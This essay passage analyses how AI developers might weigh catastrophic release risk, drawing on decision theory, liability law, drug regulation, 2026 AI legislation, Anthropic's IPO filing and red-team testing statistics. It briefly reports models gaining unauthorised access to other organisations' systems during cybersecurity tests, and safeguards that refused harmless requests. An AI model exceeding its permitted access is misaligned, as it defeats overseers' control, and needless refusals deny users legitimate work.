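Both arguments so far assume that there is a probability to estimate. Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) showed that many people treat unknown probabilities differently from known ones. In his best-known problem, an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A person draws one ball and can win $100.

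| Bet | Wins if the ball is | Chance of winning | Lowest possible chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| B | Black | Unknown | 0 |
| C | Red or yellow | Unknown | 1/3 |
| D | Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Most people prefer A to B and D to C. No set of probabilities can explain both choices. Preferring A to B implies that red is more likely than black. C and D both win on yellow, so preferring D to C implies that black is more likely than red. Ellsberg tried problems like this on leading decision theorists, and several kept their choices after he pointed out the conflict, including Leonard Savage, who had devised the axioms that the choices violate.

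Ellsberg proposed a rule that explains the pattern. The person works out each bet's expected value under their best estimate of the probabilities, and again under the worst probabilities they consider reasonable. They then combine the two:

value = ρ × (best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (worst case)

Here ρ, between 0 and 1, is their confidence in the best estimate. If ρ is 1/4 and the best estimate is that black and yellow are equally likely, the four bets are worth $33, $8, $42 and $67, which matches the common choices.

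A developer could apply Ellsberg's rule to the $2 billion release that might cause a $1 trillion disaster. If its best estimate of the risk is 1 in 10,000, the release has an expected value of $1.9 billion. If the worst reasonable estimate is 1 in 100, the expected value at that estimate is -$8 billion. Under the rule, the developer should go ahead only if its confidence in the best estimate is above 81%. If a colleague persuades it that 1 in 10 is also reasonable, the required confidence rises to 98%, so the result depends heavily on who decides which estimates are reasonable.

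When ρ is 0, only the worst case counts, so people choose the option with the best worst case. This is the *maximin* rule. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. One option leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who has no idea of the odds would be wise to take the second.

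Sunstein, an American legal scholar, also sets out the conditions under which the philosopher John Rawls thought the rule sensible. People must have no reliable probabilities, must care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and must find the worst outcome of the risky option unacceptable. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. For a release that might help someone make a biological weapon, it is easy to argue that reliable probabilities are lacking and that the worst outcome is unacceptable. It is much more doubtful that people care little about the gains, which could include new medicines. Sunstein's earlier paper *Maximin* (2019) called the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, but allowed that it may make sense when probabilities are unknown or tails are fat.

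Some economists think it is a mistake to treat unknown probabilities differently from known ones. In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) argue that people who make Ellsberg's choices will sometimes refuse free information. Suppose that, with Ellsberg's urn, someone holds bet D, which wins on black or yellow, and can find out whether the ball is yellow before deciding whether to switch. If it isn't yellow, the chance that it is black could be as low as zero, while the chance that it is red is at least 1/3. A cautious person would switch to red. But planning to switch in that case amounts to choosing bet C, which they liked less than D at the start, so by their own standards they would do better not to find out.

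This objection matters to a company that pays for tests before a release, because a decision rule that made it prefer not to know the results would be dangerous. The company can avoid this by deciding in advance what it will do after each possible result and keeping to the plan.

### Measuring and capping the worst cases

A company that finds these arguments convincing can still use numbers. One alternative to expected value is *expected shortfall*, the average result in the worst few per cent of cases, which banks use to measure trading risk. It can distinguish between choices that have the same expected value. The imaginary release from the start earns $1 billion, with a 1 in 100 chance of $2 billion in damage and a 1 in 1,000 chance of $180 billion in damage. Its expected value is $0.8 billion, the same as that of a release that earns $1 billion and always does $200 million of damage.

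| Measure | Release with a possible disaster | Release with certain damage |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | +$0.8 billion | +$0.8 billion |
| Average of worst 5% | −$3.0 billion | +$0.8 billion |
| Average of worst 1% | −$18.8 billion | +$0.8 billion |
| Average of worst 0.1% | −$179 billion | +$0.8 billion |

To use expected shortfall, the company still has to decide how much of the tail to average and how large a shortfall it will accept. Like expected value, expected shortfall is an average, so it depends on the same unseen events. For the Pareto losses above, the average of the worst 1% is $7 million if the tail index is 3 and $724 million if it is 1.1. Expected shortfall is better than expected value for comparing releases whose worst cases the company understands, but it cannot make up for a probability the company doesn't know.

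A company can also cap the probability of disaster. It rules out every release above the cap and chooses the one with the highest expected value from the rest. This addresses ruin directly, provided that the cap covers the whole series of releases. To keep the total risk over fifty releases below 1%, each release can carry a risk of at most about 1 in 5,000. If ten developers each make fifty releases at that level, their combined risk is 9.5%.

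A cap on the probability of disaster also doesn't reflect how large the disaster would be, so a company would need different caps for a $1 trillion loss and a $10 trillion one. It is also hard to prove that a release meets the cap. A developer would need about 15,000 releases without a disaster to show with 95% confidence that the risk was below 1 in 5,000, and no developer will ever have that record. Companies therefore have to use capability thresholds and other indirect evidence.

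### Precaution and the cost of delay

The *precautionary principle* puts the burden of proof on people who propose an action that might cause severe public harm. In the version that Taleb and colleagues defend, proponents must establish with near-certainty that the action is safe. Taleb and colleagues restrict the principle to harm that could spread through a whole system and be irreversible, and they recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis for local harms.

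They apply this test to nuclear power and genetically modified crops. A reactor accident can be terrible, but researchers have studied the risks extensively and the damage stays within a region, so they argue that a government can weigh costs and benefits for small amounts of nuclear power. They favor severe limits on modified crops, which can breed with wild plants and spread beyond anyone's control.

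Weitzman, who was just as worried about fat tails, disagreed about the crops. He argued that evolution had already tried many combinations of genes, so a modified plant was unlikely to overrun wild ones, and that scientists could engineer crops that can't reproduce. People can therefore agree on the principle but disagree about where it applies, and deciding where it applies requires the kind of factual judgement that the principle was meant to avoid.

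Cost-benefit analysis is suitable for a bank's lending model. The model can treat thousands of applicants unfairly, but the bank can switch it off and compensate them. But a model whose weights anyone can download is more like the crops, since its developer can't recall it. If such a model could help someone start a pandemic, the principle would forbid releasing it without near-certainty that it was safe. No test comes close to providing that, so the principle would amount to a ban.

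Taleb and colleagues also argue that people who distrust the models that predict disaster should be more cautious, not less. Greater uncertainty makes both very good and very bad outcomes more likely, and a very good outcome is no help to someone who has already been ruined. The argument is persuasive where ruin is possible, but it does not show that any particular AI release could cause ruin.

The best-known objection is that delay has risks too. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, wrote that a strong version of the principle leads "in no directions at all", because action and inaction might both do harm and it forbids both. Withholding an AI model that finds weaknesses in software might stop criminals from using it, but it also stops defenders from using it to make repairs. If releasing the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, and withholding it leaves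 a 1 in 5,000 chance of a disaster that defenders could have prevented, withholding it doubles the risk.

Sachs, defending a strong version of the precautionary principle, replies that it requires companies to investigate the dangers of their products and justify them before anyone is hurt. It does not require them to eliminate all risk, and it allows for trade-offs. This is a sensible reading, and it suits AI developers, who know more about their models than anyone else does. But if a company may justify a risk by pointing to the risks of delay, someone has to compare the two, which requires the probabilities that the principle was supposed to avoid.

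### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Giving great weight to extreme disasters creates another problem, because even a minute probability can settle the decision if the stakes are large enough. Nordhaus imagines an asteroid that the world could deflect for $10 trillion. Under the dismal theorem's formulas, before Weitzman adds his floor, people should pay the $10 trillion however unlikely the asteroid is to hit, even if the chance is 1 in 10²⁰.

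Ordinary expected value has the same difficulty with finite stakes. If a disaster would kill all 8 billion people alive, and each life is worth $10 million, the loss is $80 quadrillion. The $2 billion release would then have a negative expected value if its chance of causing that disaster were more than 1 in 40 million. Nobody can tell a chance of 1 in 40 million from one of 1 in 4 billion, yet the decision would depend on the difference. Someone could argue just as easily that withholding the model has a 1 in 40 million chance of leaving humanity without a technology that would have saved it. Sunstein describes such possible "miracles" as the mirror image of worst cases.

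One solution is to ignore any probability below a fixed cutoff, as Gardiner does when he asks that a threat be realistic. Weitzman objects that cutoffs are arbitrary and remove the part of the analysis that may matter most. They also make it possible to hide a risk by dividing it up. If every developer ignored risks below 1 in a million, 10,000 releases that each carried a risk of 1 in 2 million would pass without scrutiny, though their combined risk of disaster would be 0.5%. A cutoff on the combined risk of all releases would prevent this, but no company controls that total or has much reason to calculate it.

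## The case that the firm's own sum leaves out most of the harm

A company can estimate every probability correctly and still make a decision that is bad for everyone else, because it mainly counts the losses it bears itself. Economists call losses that fall on outsiders *externalities*. People who stress this problem care less about which decision rule a developer uses than about whether the developer counts outsiders' losses.

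### A loss larger than the firm

Lawyers call people "judgment proof" when they have too little money to pay what a court could award against them. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that such people treat any harm they might cause as no larger than what they own, so they take too little care and do risky things too often.

The release that is worth $2 billion and might cause a $1 trillion disaster breaks even at a 0.2% chance of disaster when all the harm is counted. If its developer can lose at most $50 billion, the release's expected value to the developer is $2 billion − p × $50 billion, where p is the chance of disaster. The developer then breaks even at a 4% chance, twenty times as high.

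| Most the developer can lose | Its break-even probability | Value to the developer at a 1% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 4% | +$1.5 billion |
| $250 billion | 0.8% | −$0.5 billion |
| $1 trillion (all the harm) | 0.2% | −$8 billion |

The largest developers now have a great deal to lose. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before it sold shares to the public (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) and expected to keep about $117 billion from the November sale and a private sale alongside it (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), for a total of about $248 billion. But Mowshowitz also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so suppliers would compete with victims for the money.

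The owners could lose more than the company's cash. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article carried by KSL, put Anthropic's expected valuation at $1.5 trillion before the sale. If a disaster wiped out a company of that size, the owners' break-even probability for the $2 billion release would be 0.13%, which is lower, and so stricter, than the figure that counts all the harm. The judgment-proof problem is therefore worst for smaller developers and for disasters well above $1 trillion. The owners' loss also depends on someone tracing the disaster to the company's model and making the company pay. If the chance of that were only 1 in 10, their break-even probability would rise to 1.3%.

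### How much liability can do

Under *strict liability*, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care, while under *negligence* it pays only if it didn't. Shavell found that negligence can work better when the company can't pay for all the harm.

Suppose an $80 million safeguard would cut the chance of the disaster from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000. It would remove $1 billion of expected harm, far more than it costs. Under strict liability, it would lower the $50 billion developer's expected payment only from $100 million to $50 million, so the developer wouldn't buy it. Under negligence, buying it would free the developer from the whole $100 million, so the developer would. If the safeguard cost $300 million, the developer would refuse it under either rule. Negligence also requires a court to know what reasonable care is, which AI developers still dispute.

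Insurance doesn't solve the problem by itself. Covering the full $1 trillion at a 1 in 500 risk would cost at least $2 billion. The developer's own expected loss without cover is only $100 million, so it would be paying mostly to protect the victims. A government could make insurance compulsory, which would help if the insurer can see how careful the developer is and charge accordingly. If it can't, insurance gives the developer less reason to be careful.

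Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed another remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award punitive damages for smaller accidents that came close to something much worse, so that developers would pay for the uninsurable risk in advance. Suppose a careless practice has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a $10 million accident and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the $1 trillion disaster. A developer worth $50 billion would be unable to pay $950 billion of the disaster's damage, which is an expected shortfall of $950 million. To collect that through the smaller accidents, a court would have to add $9.5 billion to each, 950 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court suggested in 2003 that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times compensation, so legislators would probably have to change the law. The court would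 also need a credible estimate of the probability of the disaster.

### When waiting helps everyone and costs one firm

A developer that delays a release pays the full cost of waiting but shares the benefit with the rest of the world. Suppose a two-month delay halves the chance of the disaster from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000 but costs $300 million in sales. The delay prevents $1 billion of expected harm, but a developer worth $50 billion would have borne at most $50 million of that, so waiting leaves it at least $250 million worse off. Much of the lost $300 million may not be a loss to the world, because the customers buy from a competitor instead. But if the competitor's model is just as dangerous, the delay may not prevent much harm.

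*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models this race formally. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI system. Each team has a capability score drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures its enmity towards rivals.

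When no team knows any capability score, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. The cut also makes disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway, where n is the number of teams. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ / (n × e)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than that. Take μ = 1 and e = 1, so that each team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. Two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and run a 50% risk of disaster, and five teams run an 80% risk. If e falls to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety, but five still run a 60% risk.

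The race is more dangerous if the teams can see one another's scores. The leader then chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, which is just enough that the second team wouldn't gain by reducing its own safety to overtake it. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the average risk rises to 67% for two teams and 83% for five.

These percentages come from an invented scale and are not forecasts. The model also assumes a single prize, while real developers release one AI model after another and several earn money at once. Its finding that more competitors and more hostility reduce safety, even when every team would suffer from the disaster, is more believable than its estimate of how much. But if customers pay more for a safer AI model, a developer gives up less by being safe than the model assumes.

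### How the drug industry adds the missing harm

Drug companies have the same incentive to underrate harm to patients. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, describe approval regulation as the main correction. A regulator requires a company to test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company can go ahead.

The testing and the veto reinforce each other. Companies run trials to the regulator's standards because they need its approval, and they test more than they would choose to because the regulator probably wants stronger evidence than they do. They also have good reason to keep the regulator's trust, because they expect to need approval for their next drug and new drugs are usually their most profitable. After approval, the regulator can still change the warnings or take the drug off the market.

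A regulator's power to refuse approval can give a firm a financial reason to stop developing a drug that endangers patients. The hypothetical drug was still worth continuing after phase II despite signs of liver damage, but a danger that lowered its chance of approval from 0.90 to 0.20, and changed nothing else, would have reduced its value from $856 million to about −$4 million.

Product liability covers some of what approval misses. In 2007, Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most US claims over its painkiller Vioxx. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled that FDA approval of a drug's label did not stop an injured patient from suing the maker under state law. Neither check is perfect. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed 26 of the 85 studies they had promised.

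### What would carry over to AI

Carpenter and Ezell set out the features that approval regulation depends on and ask whether frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models) has them.

| What approval depends on | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A definite product | A registered molecule | A model that others can retrain or build into new tools |
| Known companies | Each drug has a sponsor | The main developers are known, but cheaper methods could bring in many small ones |
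| Tests that measure the risk | Known harms, such as liver damage, in large samples of patients | No established indicators of catastrophic risk |
| Visible testing | Regulators and outside experts can follow the trials | Developers share little about their models and tests |
| Visible development | Insurers, doctors and police make unapproved drugs hard to sell | Large training runs may be visible to data centres, but foreign laboratories are harder to reach |

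They think the biggest obstacles are enforcing the rules and the lack of well-defined risks that testers can measure in large samples. People who attack a model to find its weaknesses tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Before 2008, supervisors stress-tested financial institutions but didn't test for a severe enough fall in house prices.

Regulators might need to approve some AI training as well as release, because a thief could steal an unreleased model, whereas a failed drug left on a shelf is unlikely to hurt anyone. Countries would also need to agree on rules more than they do for drugs, because AI's harms can spread across borders.

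Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of requiring approval for AI. American drug regulation began in 1906 with powers to inspect drugs and remove them from sale. Regulators began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s, and companies had to prove that their drugs worked from 1962. Regulators could likewise learn to run a stricter system for AI by starting with lighter rules, such as registering models and reporting incidents. Countries won't necessarily compete to have the weakest rules, since European drug regulators moved towards the stricter American approach. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, however, that a severe enough first disaster might leave no chance to learn from it.

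The 2024 assessment found that defined tests were missing. Cybersecurity now has one, the simulated network attack that Mythos Preview completed, but biology still has no test as good.

### Courts, insurers and governments in late 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

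New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2025, the RAISE Act, which set its threshold for catastrophe at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Before signing it that December, the governor negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's law. The maximum fine is now $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.05% of the value of the $2 billion release, and $3 million for later ones. Both laws set a numerical threshold for catastrophe, but neither requires a developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it.

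The European Union can impose larger penalties. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict a general-purpose model's market access and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, which is about $67 billion a year at that rate, and 3% of that is about $2 billion. A developer that expects to gain $1.5 billion from a release with a 1% chance of disaster would hold back if it thought a $2 billion fine was more than 75% likely. The fine doesn't depend on the disaster happening, so it is more useful than damages for very rare harms.

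Liability law is clearest for ordinary injuries. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product-liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over her son's suicide. Liability is less clear after a cyberattack or an epidemic, because a developer could argue that the criminal who misused its model caused the harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, makes producers of software, including AI, strictly liable for defects that injure people or damage their property. A developer may still avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which might be true of many unforeseen disasters.

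The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, also produced optional exclusions for generative AI. New firms have started selling specialised cover. One start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, audits AI agents and offers insurance of up to $50 million, which is one twenty-thousandth of a hypothetical $1 trillion disaster. Anthropic warned investors that no single insurer could cover a catastrophic AI incident, and that the whole industry might not be able to either, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

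Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The agreement follows the White House accord the companies signed in September. Auditors may find problems that a company's own staff miss or play down, but each company chooses its own auditor, and the commitments are voluntary and include no power like the FDA's to refuse a drug.

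Some developers want government to have that power. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares frontier models to aircraft and proposes that qualified outsiders test every model trained with more than a set amount of computation. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release that posed an unacceptable risk. Private testers might do the work under government inspection. Carpenter and Ezell's history suggests that a regulator can similarly build on existing professional standards. The proposal would close much of the gap for those four dangers, but the government could not block a release over other harms. Amodei limits the power partly to prevent political favouritism.

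### What Anthropic tells its investors

Anthropic's share prospectus, filed in October 2026, contains more than 90 pages of risk factors, including a warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

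Anthropic says that its success depends largely on having the best frontier models, and that their abilities may advance faster than its safety measures. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that it would not slow its development alone, beyond steps such as letting outside evaluators work inside the company. He thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. But five weeks after filing, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, so the prospectus was a poor guide to what the company would do, at least in the short run.

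Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing covers investors' risks at length and the public's hardly at all, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus. Securities law largely explains the imbalance. A company lists dangers to its share price partly so that shareholders can't sue it later for hiding them, and it has no similar reason to estimate harm to the public.

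Investors will have little say in a decision to delay. Anthropic has five classes of ordinary shares and sells only one to the public (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026). A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, except the trust's choice of directors (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Mowshowitz says that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The board has a safety and risk committee whose members include the chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

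This protects managers who want to release a model as much as those who want to hold one back. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly, but it doesn't have to give any of them a particular weight. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty, so someone harmed by a model could not use the duty to challenge its release.

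### Customers, reputation and slow regulators

Companies lose more from a disaster than courts make them pay. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, says that failures by AI agents could also hurt investors through tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower releases and lost trust among business customers. A developer that markets itself as more careful than its rivals has even more to lose.

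Reputation restrains a firm most when its own customers are at risk. A bank will drop a supplier whose model leaks its records, but it has less reason to leave one whose model helped a stranger attack a hospital. Customers can also push for fewer precautions. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic was trying to relax some Mythos and Fable safeguards after customers complained about refusals. Anthropic may have been right to do so, since some of the blocked requests were harmless, but the customers were not complaining on behalf of the people an attack might hurt.

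Regulators' decisions can be lopsided too. Officials get the blame when a drug they approved kills people, but seldom when patients die waiting for one. Amodei says that drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through regulation in the United States and Europe. He worries more that regulators will delay medicines discovered with AI than that they will miss the dangers, although he wants a stronger regulator for AI itself. He argues that AI brings new dangers while making medicines safer and more predictable. Both policies would also suit his company, which would sell more AI to a faster drug industry and could afford tests that smaller competitors might struggle to pay for.

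AI models become outdated much faster than drugs. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 after about three months and its successor after about two, so a six-month review would have kept each off the market until after its replacement was ready. If such a review halved the value of the $2 billion release, it would be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of the $1 trillion disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points. If that chance was 1 in 10,000 to begin with, even a perfect review could prevent only $100 million of expected harm, at a cost of $1 billion.

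Developers also leave out benefits that they can't charge for. If a release earns its developer $2 billion and brings other people another $20 billion, a 1% chance of the disaster still leaves the world $12 billion better off on average. But a developer with $300 billion to lose would expect to lose $3 billion, more than it would earn, and would hold the release back. Making companies pay for all the harm they cause, without crediting them for the benefits to others, can therefore stop releases that are worth the risk.

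## Whether tests before release can detect rare severe harm

A company that includes severe harm in an expected-value calculation needs to estimate how likely that harm is. A company with a fixed risk limit needs evidence that its system is within the limit, and a regulator with a veto needs grounds for using it. Most of that evidence has to come from tests before release. Drug companies have run such tests for a long time, and their stage gates seem to have become better at stopping drugs that don't work. Their record of finding rare harms is much worse.

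### Stopping drugs that do not work

*Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* (Zhu, 2021) describes how Pfizer reviewed its phase II decisions on 44 programmes to find out why so many drugs failed. The reviewers looked for evidence that enough of the drug reached its site of action, that it bound to its target there, and that the binding had the intended biological effect. Ten of the 44 programmes went on to phase III, including eight of the 14 with all three kinds of evidence and none of the 12 with partial evidence or none. If the evidence made no difference, all eight programmes that advanced would fall in the first of those two groups only about one time in 500. In 43% of cases, the reviewers couldn't tell whether anyone had tested the drug's mechanism properly, so Pfizer had paid for a trial without learning whether the idea behind the drug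 was wrong.

The review covered past decisions, so it can't show that gathering the evidence caused the success. Scientists can measure a drug's effects more easily in diseases they understand well, and drugs for those diseases probably succeed more often anyway. Pfizer also decided for itself whether a drug advanced to phase III, and managers who saw good evidence would have been more willing to advance it.

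Between 2005 and 2010, AstraZeneca took more drugs into late-stage trials than the industry average, but more of them failed there, according to BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018). In 2011 the company began to reorganise its research around five questions. *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) lists them as whether a project had the right target, tissue, safety, patients and commercial potential. The share of drug candidates that got from nomination to the end of phase III rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016.

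The reform probably helped, but several other things could have raised the figure:

- AstraZeneca changed many things at once, including how it chose patients and modelled doses, so *Six decades of evidence* warns against crediting any one of them.
- Failure rates were falling across the industry, according to *The endless frontier?*, although the change in phase III was too uncertain to count as a trend.
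- A company that starts with an unusually bad record will tend to improve even if it changes nothing.
- BioCentury points out that the successes involved well-established targets and conventional kinds of drug, which leaves open how the method would do with new biology.

The later period is also shorter than the six and a half years that the three phases of trials usually take, so the 19% must mostly combine the results of different drugs at different stages. Neither figure counts good drugs that a gate stopped by mistake, so a company can raise its success rate by stopping nearly everything.

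### Better tests or more tests

Drug research became far faster between 1950 and 2010, yet the inflation-adjusted cost of each new drug rose nearly 100-fold. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) offers an explanation based on *predictive validity*, the correlation between a drug candidate's score on a test and its result on a later, more definitive measure, ultimately success in patients. A correlation of 1 means the test ranks candidates perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

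Suppose a company tests many candidates and develops the one with the best score. The table gives that candidate's expected true quality, in standard deviations above the average candidate, if scores and true quality both follow bell curves, as in the main version of their model.

| Candidates tested | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.6 | Correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.76 |
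| 1,000 | 1.62 | 1.94 | 2.27 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 | 2.31 | 2.70 |

In drug discovery, raising the correlation between screening results and patient outcomes from 0.5 to 0.6 helps about as much as testing ten times as many candidates. Scannell and Bosley found this across a wide range of conditions, and in some the improvement was worth testing 100 times as many. *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, gives an example from the history of antibiotics. Screens of a few hundred compounds in live animals around 1930 produced more than screens of about ten million compounds against isolated targets in the late 1990s.

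The result applies best where fewer than about one drug candidate in ten is good, which describes laboratory and animal research better than human trials. It is also hard to act on, because companies never give rejected candidates to patients and so can't find out how many of them were good, and because it takes hundreds of results to tell a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7.

An AI developer can choose between writing more test prompts and writing more realistic ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real queries from chatbot users. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This is weak evidence against the tests, because ordinary users aren't attackers, and a good test of misuse should look unlike ordinary use. Settling whether the tests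 are realistic would take a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none that is public. Without one, nobody can calculate how well these tests predict the harms that matter most.

### The rule of three

Suppose a drug causes liver failure in a fraction p of patients, and a trial of n patients sees no cases. The chance of that is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it to 5% gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

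(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Under the *rule of three*, if none of 300 patients has liver failure, the 95% upper bound on the risk is 1 in 100. The bound is not an estimate of the risk, which could be zero. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that when a trial finds no harm, readers should ask how hard the researchers looked for it and how long they followed the patients. If doctors in the trial would have missed half the cases, the bound should be twice as high.

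The rule works only for harms that almost never happen without the drug, so it doesn't apply to heart attacks, which many people have anyway. If 1% of patients would have a heart attack during a trial, and the drug raises that to 2%, a company needs about 2,300 patients on the drug and 2,300 on a placebo to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial of 300 patients would have a 95% chance of revealing a 1% risk of a harm that never happens otherwise.

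### Vioxx

Merck began selling Vioxx in 1999 as an arthritis painkiller that would cause less stomach bleeding than older ones. The original safety data covered about 5,000 patients and showed no increase in heart attacks or strokes. But according to The Pink Sheet Daily's *Vioxx Cardiovascular Safety Raised Concerns During Original NDA Review*, some of the regulator's reviewers found it difficult to draw meaningful conclusions from so few events, with patients on different doses for different lengths of time. They saw a need for more studies.

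The first strong warning came from VIGOR, a trial designed to compare effects on the stomach and gut. Merck gave 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis either a high dose of Vioxx or naproxen, an older painkiller. Vioxx roughly halved serious stomach and gut damage, but 0.5% of the Vioxx patients (about 20 people) had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of the naproxen patients (about 4). Because the trial had no placebo group, the investigators could suggest that Vioxx was harmless and naproxen protected the heart, as aspirin does. To explain the whole gap, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* describes the dispute that followed.

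Merck sent the results to the FDA in June 2000. The label carried a warning about heart risks from April 2002, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*. APPROVe, a placebo-controlled trial of whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel, settled the argument. Among its 2,586 patients, 3.6% of those on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event within three years, compared with 2.0% on placebo, as NEJM Clinician reported. That is about one extra event for every 62 patients on Vioxx. The difference appeared only after 18 months of treatment, so a one-year trial would have missed it. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, more than four years after it sent the FDA the earlier results.

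Estimates of the harm from rofecoxib differ widely. Graham (2004), in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, told the US Senate that an FDA study he had worked on estimated nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths, which he called extremely conservative. His team later estimated between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, suggest up to 1.3 million heart attacks and strokes worldwide. They multiplied the extra risk in the APPROVe trial, 16 in 1,000, by the 80 million people who took the drug. Their estimate is probably far too high, since many of those people must have taken it for much less than the trial's three years.

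A company that had foreseen Merck's settlement over Vioxx might still have launched the drug. Merck faced about 26,600 lawsuits in the United States, according to PharmTech. The $4.85 billion settlement equalled about nine months of the company's profit, and some analysts had expected it to pay as much as $25 billion (California Healthline's *Merck Reaches $4.85B Vioxx Settlement To End Thousands of Lawsuits*). The settlement was less than two years of the drug's sales, which the Los Angeles Times' *Merck’s Vioxx tactic pays off* put at $2.5 billion a year.

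### How much a clean test of an AI model proves

AI developers try to make their own models produce harmful answers before release, a practice called *red-teaming*. Kaur's July 2026 paper works out how reassured they should be when red-teaming produces no harmful answers.

Kaur supposes that a model is one of two kinds. An unsafe one gives a harmful answer to a fraction p of the test prompts, and an acceptable one to half that fraction. The *likelihood ratio* is the chance of a test result if the model is unsafe, divided by the chance of the same result if it is acceptable. For n prompts with no harmful answers,

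likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

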